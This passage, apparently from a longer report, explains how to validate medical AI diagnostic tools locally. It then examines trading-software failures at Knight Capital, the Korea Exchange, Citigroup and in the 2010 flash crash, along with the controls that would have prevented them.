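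Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made it less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Those orders had been a clue, much like the chest tube, since a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Epic also conceded much of the researchers' point when it began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients first.

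### How prevalence changes the meaning of a flag

As the earlier example of one correct flag in twelve showed, flags are less reliable where the disease is rare. The share that are correct depends on prevalence, the share of patients who are ill:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With sensitivity and specificity both at 90 percent:

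- If 1 percent of patients are ill: 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099) = about 8 percent
- If 10 percent of patients are ill: 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 50 percent

This calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, and odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, an even chance.

Zech and colleagues tested pneumonia models at different hospitals, setting the threshold at each so that the model caught 95 percent of cases. When the model trained at Mount Sinai flagged a scan, it was right 48 percent of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.4 percent of the time at the NIH, mainly because pneumonia was much rarer at the NIH. The model's specificity also fell, from 43 to 18 percent, but even if it had stayed at 43 percent, only about 2 percent of the flags at the NIH would have been correct.

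A hospital should therefore ignore a manufacturer's figure for the share of correct flags unless its own patients are ill about as often as those in the manufacturer's test. It can put its own prevalence into the formula with the published sensitivity and specificity. This gives only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals. For example, sensitivity can be lower at a clinic that sees patients early in their illness, when the signs of disease on scans are fainter.

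### How current commercial tools perform

Commercial tools have usually had more testing than the COVID-19 models, and some perform well at new sites. But their results still vary between sites and products. When seven retinal algorithms from five companies graded the same 311,604 images of US veterans, taken between 2006 and 2018, their sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent.

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that US regulators cleared to detect diabetic retinopathy by itself. In its main trial of 900 people, it had 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) reports 95.9 percent sensitivity but only 68.5 percent specificity. About 32 percent of healthy patients therefore got a false alarm, compared with about 9 percent in the trial, and fewer than half of its positive results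 were correct. A competing product, RetCAD, had 88.0 percent sensitivity and 94.7 percent specificity in the same test. A clinic with few specialists might prefer RetCAD because it sends them fewer healthy people, while a clinic most worried about missing disease might accept IDx-DR's false alarms in return for its higher sensitivity.

In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 from more than 600,000 patients screened with Google's retinal tool. For severe or worse disease, the tool's sensitivity was 97.0 percent and its specificity was 96.4 percent, and it graded the cases it missed as moderate. These results are reassuring about routine use, but most of the researchers worked for Google, and severe disease is easier to see than the milder disease that counted in the IDx-DR test.

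*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a test of a commercial model on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The AUC was 0.93, counting both the cancers found at screening and those that appeared between rounds. The Norwegian researchers estimated that letting the model decide which examinations needed human reading could cut radiologists' readings by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. Removing the second reading of every mammogram would cut readings by only half, so a 70 percent cut means that no radiologist would look at some of the mammograms. That goes well beyond the MASAI trial, and the estimate comes from old scans, which cannot show how radiologists would behave under the new arrangement.

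### How to run a local validation

Local validation means testing the tool on the patients and equipment of the site that will use it. The first step is to collect scans from consecutive patients at every scanner and clinic that will use the tool. The sample should include any blurred or badly positioned images, and none of the scans should have been available to the developer.

The number of diseased scans matters most, because they determine how precisely the site can measure sensitivity. If the true figure is about 90 percent and the site wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way, it needs:

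1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² = about 138 diseased scans

If 1 percent of patients are ill, that means collecting about 13,800 consecutive scans. Most sites will find it easier to take all their known cases from the past few years and add a random sample of healthy patients. They then have to calculate the share of correct flags from the formula above, because disease is far more common in the sample than in the clinic.

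Next, the site needs a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether each patient had the disease. For a tumour, this might be a biopsy result, or a year or more without symptoms. Old radiology reports are easier to use, but if the radiologist missed a cancer, the scan will count as healthy and the model will be marked wrong for finding the cancer. If a panel of experts re-reads the scans instead, they shouldn't see the model's answers first.

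The site should then break the results down by scanner, by department and by patient characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, because a good average can hide one scanner on which the model fails. Most of these groups will contain too few diseased scans for a reliable sensitivity figure, but healthy scans are plentiful, so a scanner with twice the usual rate of false alarms will stand out quickly. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes AutoQC, a free program that summarises a large collection of X-rays and picks out images for a person to inspect. Its developers intended it for people building models, but a hospital could use it to look for oddities such as Mount Sinai's reversed images.

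If the manufacturer allows the site to adjust the threshold, the team should choose it on half of the sample and measure performance on the other half. Choosing and measuring on the same scans is a mild form of leakage that makes the tool look better than it is. Zech and colleagues could set a threshold for 95 percent sensitivity at each hospital because they already knew which patients had pneumonia, but a hospital using the tool on new patients has to set it in advance.

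The tool can then run silently for some weeks, processing each new scan without showing radiologists the results. Unlike a test on old images, this can show whether scans reach the software in the right format, how long results take, how many images the tool rejects and how many it flags on a normal day. A silent run in the Thai clinics would probably have exposed the rejected photographs and the slow uploads before any patient had to make a second trip. The hospital needs to decide in advance what to do if the tool flags something serious that the radiologist has not reported. A second doctor could review those cases soon after the radiologist signs the report. A silent run can't show how radiologists will react to the tool's advice or how well the tool will perform as patients and equipment change.

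Finally, the site applies an acceptance rule, which it should have written down before seeing any results. Suppose the tool flags 132 of 150 diseased scans, a measured sensitivity of 88 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 82 to 92 percent. The tool passes if the rule requires a measured sensitivity of 85 percent, but fails if the rule requires confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85 percent. After months of work and perhaps a signed contract, people will be tempted to choose whichever reading passes the tool. The rule should also set limits for false alarms per day, rejected images and the worst-performing scanner, and name the person who can refuse the tool.

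### Whether small hospitals can do this

One objection is that a small hospital could not do this. A screening unit that reads 5,000 mammograms a year and finds six cancers per 1,000 will see 30 cancers a year, so it would need more than four years to collect 138. It may also have no statistician and no radiologist with time to re-read old scans. Smaller samples give imprecise estimates. For example, a tool that catches 30 cancers out of 30 could still have a true sensitivity of only about 90 percent. If regulators insisted on full local validation, small hospitals might go without useful tools, and in places like rural Thailand the alternative is waiting weeks for a specialist.

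Several hospitals, or a national body, can pool their scans into a shared test set and run each product on it once for everybody. During the pandemic, the UK's National Health Service held back part of its national collection of COVID-19 chest images for testing models. Whoever runs a shared set must keep it secret from developers, or it will soon leak into training data. They also need to check it for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to do this with networks that are given only one irrelevant feature, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the diseased scans from the healthy ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public set of COVID-19 X-rays, and none in three sets that medical professionals had put together.

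Another response is accreditation, in which an outside body checks that a hospital has sound procedures for choosing and testing its tools. The American College of Radiology started one such scheme, ARCH-AI, in 2024. The College expects a department to keep an inventory of its AI tools, review each one before use and monitor its results. This helps a small hospital that doesn't know where to begin, but accreditation does not show that a particular model works on a particular scanner.

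Shared test sets seem the better way to deal with the shortage of diseased scans, since they can measure sensitivity far more precisely than a small hospital could. They don't show whether the hospital's own equipment sends the software usable images, but the hospital can check that without many diagnosed cases. Most departments that can install the software can also run it silently for a few weeks and count the rejected images and the flags per scanner. A hospital that can't do this will have to rely on its radiologists and patients to find the software's faults once it is in use.

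## Changing the software of a live trading system: the Knight Capital loss

A test before installation covers only the version tested, and trading firms rarely keep one version for long. Knight Capital Group was an American broker that handled about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. Its *Form 10-K* for 2012 describes how the firm continually modified its trading models to stay competitive. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in a software release, the step in which staff install new code on the machines that run it.

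The fullest account is the SEC's order of October 2013, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The software at fault was Knight's rule-based order router.

### Old code and a reused flag

The router once had a feature called Power Peg. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which its author calls a second- or third-hand account, traders used Power Peg to keep an order open at a fixed price, and the router renewed the order each time it filled. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the renewals when they reached the intended total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in the router.

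In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence, which disconnected it from Power Peg. If an order had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept trading until somebody intervened. The SEC found that Knight never retested Power Peg. According to the second-hand account, however, the tests for Power Peg did begin to fail, and programmers deleted them because nobody used the feature any more.

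The fault did no harm for seven years because no order activated Power Peg. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a Retail Liquidity Program, which would offer small investors slightly better prices from 1 August 2012. Gandel (2012) reported in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* that the exchange intended the program partly to take business from Knight, so Knight had good reason to be ready on the first day.

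Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, so that the router could recognise orders for the new program. The flag had once switched on Power Peg, and according to the second-hand account, the order format had no spare flags left. "Yes" now meant the Retail Liquidity Program on servers with the new code, but still meant Power Peg on servers with the old code. Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same release, which would have made the reuse safe as long as every server received the new code.

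### Why the staged release did not help

The router ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them each day. A technician failed to copy it to one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a different version, in which a script copied the code, skipped a server that was down for maintenance and still reported success. Its count of ten servers also differs from the SEC's, so the SEC's findings are safer to rely on. But if the script did report success, a second technician who read its report would have seen nothing wrong. In either version, comparing the code on the servers would have caught the mistake.

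A staged release is supposed to limit the damage from bad code. Staff install the code on one machine, watch it for a while and continue only if the results look normal. At Knight, however, no customer orders for the new program arrived until 1 August, so the new code was barely used during the days when staff could have watched it. The dangerous server was also the one that Knight had not changed, so checking the seven updated servers would have shown them working normally.

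Knight reportedly sent a few test orders for the program through one live server, which happened to have the new code. Only one of the eight servers lacked that code, so a test on one server chosen at random would miss the fault seven times in eight, and a test on four would miss it half the time.

Knight had installed the software in stages, but it switched on the new orders on every server at once. It would have been safer on 1 August to send one small order to each server in turn, with a cap on how much the router could trade. With an order for 100 shares and a cap of 1,000, the eighth server would have bought 900 shares too many and stopped.

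### The morning of 1 August

At 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of employees about the router. Some customers' orders for trading before the market opened had produced an error described as "Power Peg disabled". By the open at 9:30, the system had sent 97 emails. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The emails named a feature that Knight had retired nine years earlier, so anyone who looked into one might have found the missed server before the market opened.

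When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's order system had a record that the customers' orders were full, but it didn't pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders turned into more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks. Averaged over that time, the pace was:

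- Executions: 4 million ÷ 2,700 seconds = about 1,500 a second
- Shares: 397 million ÷ 2,700 seconds = about 147,000 a second
- Loss: $460 million ÷ 45 minutes = about $10 million a minute

The last figure spreads the final loss over the 45 minutes. Knight could only find out how much it had lost by closing its unintended positions. It had ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Buying on that scale pushes the price up, and selling again pushes it back down, which probably explains much of the loss of about 7 cents on every dollar of stock.

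Senior staff could see a large position building as soon as the market opened. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million. At the router's average pace of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions per second, the account would have passed its limit almost immediately. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The account also held positions from other sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

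The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, was little help because it showed positions only after the trades had happened and fell behind when trading was heavy. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching the screen had to memorize them. Knight also had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5 percent of the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had.

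### How the attempted repair made things worse

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this. Its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading, and they looked through eight sets of software before finding it, according to Bloomberg News. Some people in the industry were puzzled that this took 45 minutes, since a firm can usually switch off a trading program instantly.

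During the search, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, although those servers had been working correctly. Returning to an earlier version is called a rollback, and it is often sensible because the latest change is a likely cause of a new failure. But orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code the seven servers treated the flag as a call for Power Peg, so all eight servers could now send child orders without stopping.

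The old version had seemed safe on 31 July only because no orders carried the flag. A rollback restores the old software but does not stop the new orders from coming in. To reverse the release safely, Knight had to stop sending flagged orders to the router before removing the new code. Disconnecting the router would have been better still, because it would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC's order does not state how much of the loss came before the rollback and how much came after, though according to the second-hand account the losses accelerated.

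Knight could have discovered the problem with its rollback in advance. If staff had installed the old version on a test system with no connection to the market and sent it an order with the flag set, Power Peg would have started there.

### What the missing controls would have cost

Several controls could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller, and most were cheap.

| What went wrong | Control | Main cost |
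|---|---|---|
| Power Peg stayed in the router after 2003 | Delete unused code promptly | Programmers' time, and some risk of breaking code that depends on it |
| Programmers moved the counter in 2005 | Retest every feature that an order can still switch on | Keeping tests for features nobody uses |
| The old flag got a new meaning | Create a new flag | Changing every program that reads the order format |
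| One server kept the old code | Compare versions on all servers before the open and shut out any that differ | A short script, and sometimes a day with one server fewer |
| Nobody acted on 97 emails | Send an alert for any kind of error that first appears after a release | Some false alarms |
| All the new orders started at once | Begin with small orders on each server, under a cap | Part of the first day's business |
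| The router traded more than customers had ordered | Compare orders out with orders in | A small delay, or a separate program to do the comparison |
| Staff made repairs during live trading | Rehearse a stop, and name who can order it | Lost business when the alarm is false |

The version check looks like the most worthwhile safeguard, because it takes little work and would have prevented the whole event. Deleting the old code was also a good idea, but Knight did it in the same release that gave the flag its new meaning, so one copying mistake left a server without either change. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in an earlier release, the failure would have required staff to miss the same server twice.

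Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* ranks the failure to retest in 2005 as the biggest mistake and the lack of a second technician as perhaps the least serious. This ranking is fair as a measure of carelessness, but a firm deciding what to fix first should also consider how much work each fix takes. A second technician can check eight servers in minutes.

Varma also disputes the SEC's complaint that the router lacked controls of its own. Other parts of Knight's system had already checked the orders, and in Varma's view code that only receives instructions from other code would not normally repeat the checks, just as a program doesn't ask for a user's password at every step. This rule is reasonable for many kinds of software, but the earlier checks covered 212 customer orders and could not have covered the millions of child orders that the router then created.

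The comparison doesn't have to delay any orders, though speed is a better objection to it. According to the second-hand account, Knight built the router to be fast and left most risk checks to other machines. A separate program could add up the executions once a second and disconnect the router if they exceeded what customers had ordered. At the average pace, one second of bad trading would have cost about $170,000.

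A rehearsed shutdown procedure costs more because it will sometimes stop a healthy system. Knight's revenue in 2011 was about $1.4 billion, or $5.6 million per trading day. Closing the firm for a day over a false alarm would therefore have cost about as much in revenue as 33 seconds of the losses on 1 August. Some customers might also have left, but many left after the real failure anyway. The SEC said that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

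Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million at Monday's market open. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. In its compliance reviews, staff likewise listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

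### What became of Knight

Knight first put the loss at $440 million, more than twice its 2011 pre-tax profit of $187 million. Finextra's *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch* gives later figures of $457.6 million in trading losses and $461.1 million with related costs. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved at least 30 percent from the start of trading, so Knight had to bear the cost of nearly all the rest.

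Knight's share price fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days. In a filing reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm acknowledged substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. On 6 August, a group of investors paid $400 million for preferred shares convertible into about 73 percent of the company. Gandel (2012) reported that trading on Knight Match, a system popular with high-frequency traders, fell by 44 percent in August.

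Getco, one of the firms that rescued Knight, outbid another trading firm, Virtu, and merged with Knight in July 2013. Virtu bought the combined company four years later. In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, far less than the trading loss, and required it to pay for an independent consultant to review its software releases and risk controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was the first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

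### The Korea Exchange halt of 2025

Faulty releases still occur in trading, though most do far less damage. *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Mismanaging Order Algorithms*, by Barrentine, describes a US firm that sent 635 orders at prices well away from the market and paid a $100,000 fine. Barrentine thought the firm could probably have avoided the case by properly testing a change to its technology.

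In March 2025 a new kind of order stopped all trading in shares on KOSPI, South Korea's main stock market, for seven minutes. It was the first complete halt during regular hours since the Korea Exchange took its present form in 2005, according to The Korea Times' *Korea Exchange faces scrutiny over system failure that caused KOSPI outage* (2025). The Korea Exchange had introduced the new orders around 4 March, when a competing platform, Nextrade, opened.

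The exchange explained the halt the same day, and Asia Business Daily's *Exchange System Failure* reported the details. A midpoint order trades halfway between the best price to buy and the best price to sell. Shares under 2,000 won trade in steps of one won, so if the best prices are 1,028 and 1,029 won, the midpoint is 1,028.5. The software dropped the half won. When it applied an older rule that prevented traders from buying shares from themselves, it also left midpoint orders out of its count of available shares. On 18 March, both things happened in the shares of Dong Yang Steel Pipe. The number of shares the software calculated would trade differed from the number that did, and the mismatch stopped the whole market.

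As at Knight, a new feature had exposed a problem in how older code handled orders. The midpoint orders had worked for up to two weeks because none had yet involved both cheap shares and the self-trading rule. A test that deliberately combined all three could have revealed the problem, but waiting longer between stages of a release would not necessarily have done so.

The consequences were much milder than at Knight because the exchange's software compared the two numbers and stopped when they differed, a check that Knight's router lacked. But the exchange's check was too broad, since a fault in one company's shares stopped trading in all the others. After the market reopened, the exchange kept that company's shares suspended until 3 p.m. It also planned joint checks with Nextrade every weekend until the end of April.

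## Blocking erroneous orders and halting trading

Most checks in trading are simpler than the one that halted the Korea Exchange, and compare an order with a preset limit. A large order goes through several of these checks before it reaches the market. The entry screen checks what the trader has typed, the firm's central systems check the order again, and the algorithm that carries it out has its own limits on price and volume. If all of these fail, someone at the firm can use a kill switch, which cancels the firm's open orders and stops it from sending more. After that, only the exchange can intervene, by refusing trades at extreme prices or halting trading.

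Some limits are hard blocks, which stop an order outright. Others are soft alerts, which the trader can dismiss.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rule is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which dates from November 2010. It applies to any broker that can send orders to an exchange, for itself or for customers. The broker's systems must reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a credit or capital limit, that look like duplicates, or whose price or size is out of line. The broker has to control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. Knight Capital had limits in 2012 but still broke the rule, because those limits could not stop an order.

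The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, are more specific. They have applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. A firm needs five kinds of check on orders before they go out:

- A price collar rejects an order priced too far from the market.
- A maximum value caps the money in one order.
- A maximum volume caps the number of shares in one order.
- A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends in a given time.
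- An execution throttle switches off a strategy that has run a set number of times, until a person switches it on again.

The firm must also be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Both sets of rules require suitable limits, but neither specifies their values. A firm can therefore have every required control and still set a limit too high to catch any erroneous orders.

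### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. Within 15 minutes the firm had sold $1.4 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, both investigated. Each gave its account in a *Final Notice* (2024).

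Citigroup was making the sale to hedge part of the risk it was taking on from a customer who was selling futures on a world share index. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the basket of shares was not available, so the trader entered the trade directly in the order system. The screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of the index, and the trader typed 58 million in the box for units. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

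The trader did check the total. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, and a minus sign probably doesn't look odd on a sale. The trader did not look at other fields that showed the correct total. An empty field or an error message would have been much safer than a made-up price.

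At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up box appeared with 711 warnings in a single list, which showed 18 lines at a time. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft alerts. The most useful warning, that the whole basket was over a $100 million limit, was at the bottom of the list. Because price data was missing, it gave no figure and stated only that the system could not find the total. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft alerts, and overrode them without scrolling down. A final box then showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their correct total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

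The hard blocks applied separately to the order for each stock, with a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion ($444 billion ÷ 349), so most of the orders passed. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the limit. London had no hard block on the basket as a whole, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, and the same limit in London would have stopped the mistaken basket, which was more than a hundred times as large.

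| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system could not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

In a short summary, the FCA credits Citigroup's controls with blocking $255 billion, but $7 billion of that failed to reach the market only because data were missing or the local exchange was closed for a holiday.

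### The algorithm's own bounds

The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that spreads an order over the day, following each share's usual trading pattern. It released only a small part in the first few minutes, which is the main reason Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion. The trading system also suspended most of the orders after they had started, 226 of them because they were generating messages too fast.

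Another control was meant to suspend an order when the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May an index of shares in continental Europe fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes. That is a large fall for an index, but few single shares fell by 15 percent, and the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5 percent limit would have suspended more orders, though it did not estimate how many. A firm that loosens a limit in an emergency could set an expiry date so that the change does not stay in place unreviewed.

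Suspending an order is also a weaker safeguard than cancelling it. The 242 suspended orders remained in the system, and Citigroup's monitoring staff normally had the power to release them.

### Who noticed first

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 a.m., partly by luck. While checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the customer's trade correctly, the trader opened a screen showing the desk's overall position. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, it showed a position of $800 million that would gain if share prices fell, and that position was growing quickly.

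Two teams were supposed to catch erroneous orders sooner. The desk that monitored internal orders was on leave that morning and had handed over its duties, eight minutes before the trade, to a desk that usually looked after outside customers. The covering desk received 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million, and did not pass them on. Its staff had seen that the market was falling and were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why. The other team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

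Cancelling the order was also slow. The trader needed several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30, three and a half minutes after noticing the mistake. At the average pace of about $1.7 million a second, Citigroup sold roughly another $350 million of shares in that time. RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill switch, but a switch that works only on the third or fourth attempt is expensive at this speed. A firm can check beforehand how quickly its switch works by occasionally cancelling a small live order and timing it.

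Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The two British fines totaled £61.6 million after 30 percent discounts for settling. Germany's regulator, BaFin, also fined the group's Frankfurt subsidiary about €13 million. According to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for ‘Fat Finger’ Trades* (2024), the subsidiary had outsourced its monitoring.

The Prudential Regulation Authority took a harsher view partly because it and Citigroup's own auditors had warned the firm about its trading controls several times since 2018. It also found that Citigroup tested its systems one by one and never followed an order through all of them. An end-to-end test with one data feed switched off might have revealed the −1. Within eleven days Citigroup had set a $4 billion hard block on baskets, cut the limit for each share to $250 million and returned the price bound to 5 percent.

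### What supervisors found afterwards

The FCA later examined ten firms that trade with their own money and concluded in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that all ten had adequate checks on outgoing orders. Many placed the checks on the server that every order passes through, so no trading program could bypass them. But some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff did not understand how the controls worked. Testing was unsophisticated at some firms and undocumented at others. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten.

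These results are encouraging, but the firms they cover do a different kind of business from Citigroup's desk. Programs generate most of the orders at these firms, so fewer people enter orders by hand. Citigroup had also reviewed its controls every year, but an outside review later found that its 2021 review had missed a wrongly recorded limit and that two of the order system's controls were missing from the firm's list.

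In the EU, national regulators jointly checked firms' order limits in 2024 to follow up on the sudden fall in Nordic share prices on the day of Citigroup's mistake. ESMA reported that most firms had such limits but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Its non-binding 2026 briefing is stricter than many firms' practices. Under the briefing, a block does not count as hard if the trader or the trader's own desk can lift it, and traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. To dismiss a soft alert, the trader should have to take an active step, such as retyping the order size, and monitoring staff should also see the alert.

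Retyping the size would probably have helped at Citigroup, but the trader believed that 58 million was the right number and might have typed it again in the same box. Asking for the value in dollars would have been better, because the software could then have compared the answer with its own total of $444 billion.

ESMA also wants firms to apply limits to each child order and to the running total. A program stuck in a loop can send any number of small orders that each pass the per-order check, as Knight's router did.

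### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Citigroup's algorithm followed a schedule based on past trading, so heavy trading on the day did not make it sell faster. Twelve years earlier, a program that sold faster when trading was heavy played a large part in the best-known flash crash, in which prices fell and recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, described the crash in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

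Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index. The company used a program set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes. Once in the previous twelve months, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using methods that took price and time into account.

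Tying sales to volume makes a program sell faster in a busy market, which can usually absorb more. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then sold them to one another within seconds. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The program counted all these trades as volume and sold faster.

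Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands six times within that minute, including the original sale.

| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells 9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 20,000 + 6 × 1,800 = 30,800 | 2,772 |
| 3 | 20,000 + 6 × 2,772 = 36,632 | 3,297 |
| 4 | 20,000 + 6 × 3,297 = 39,782 | 3,580 |

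The program has doubled its sales even though nobody outside the loop has traded more. Each contract it sells in one minute adds 0.09 × 6 = 0.54 of a contract to its sales in the next, so sales level off at 1,800 ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 3,900 a minute. If each contract changed hands more than eleven times, each sale would add more than one contract to the next minute's sales, and the program would keep accelerating until it had nothing left to sell. The example leaves out falling prices, which made matters worse on the day by leading other people to sell as well. An instruction to stop if the price fell by, say, 2 percent would have interrupted the process whatever the volume.

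Between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. the futures fell by more than 5 percent. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange, CME, paused trading for five seconds. Its software does this automatically when the next trades would push the price outside a set range. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price steadied and then rose, even though the program kept selling for several more minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had recovered. Trading firms had set their own limits, and many of their programs stopped automatically when prices moved abnormally. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders were then filled at placeholder bids as low as one cent, which dealers had posted without expecting to trade at them. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' prices minutes earlier. The market-wide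 halt was not triggered because it required a fall of at least 10 percent, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that large would not have triggered it.

People still disagree about the cause. CME defended the mutual fund company, pointing out that the company sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising again. This is consistent with the staff report, according to which about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts had been sold by 2:45. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. Such orders can push prices down by making it seem that there are more sellers than there are. But Sarao had switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when the market did not crash. Kirilenko and colleagues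 found that the high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour, which suggests that they passed on the selling pressure but did not start it.

The most likely explanation is the combination of a nervous market with few buyers and a large seller that would accept any price. A price limit in the selling program would have reduced the damage, no matter who had caused the shortage of buyers.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

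After the crash, US exchanges adopted price bands for single shares. For large companies, the band is normally 5 percent either side of the average price over the past five minutes. Trades cannot take place outside it, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because the band follows recent prices, it stops a sudden jump but allows a steady slide. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, 13 percent stops it for another 15, and 20 percent closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

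European exchanges set their own bands and halts. Planet Compliance, a news site for compliance staff, summarises ESMA guidelines under which an exchange should announce a halt immediately, along with its type and when it ends. Otherwise, a trader in Paris who doesn't know why a share has stopped trading in Stockholm may assume that something is seriously wrong.

### One share of SK Hynix

An exchange's price band limits which trades can happen there, but not how others use its prices. At 8 a.m. on 28 July 2026, one share of the South Korean chip maker SK Hynix traded at 1,272,000 won on Nextrade, the Korea Exchange's competitor. This was the lowest price allowed under the 30 percent limit on daily falls, as the stock had closed at 1,816,000 won the day before. Buyers arrived about two minutes later, and the price went back to around 1.7 million won.

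By then the trade had caused losses on TradeXYZ, a platform on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid where people bet on share prices with up to ten times their own money. TradeXYZ gets outside market prices through software called an oracle. At 8 a.m. each day the oracle switches from the platform's own prices to those on Nextrade, so it used the price from a trade of one share as the price of SK Hynix.

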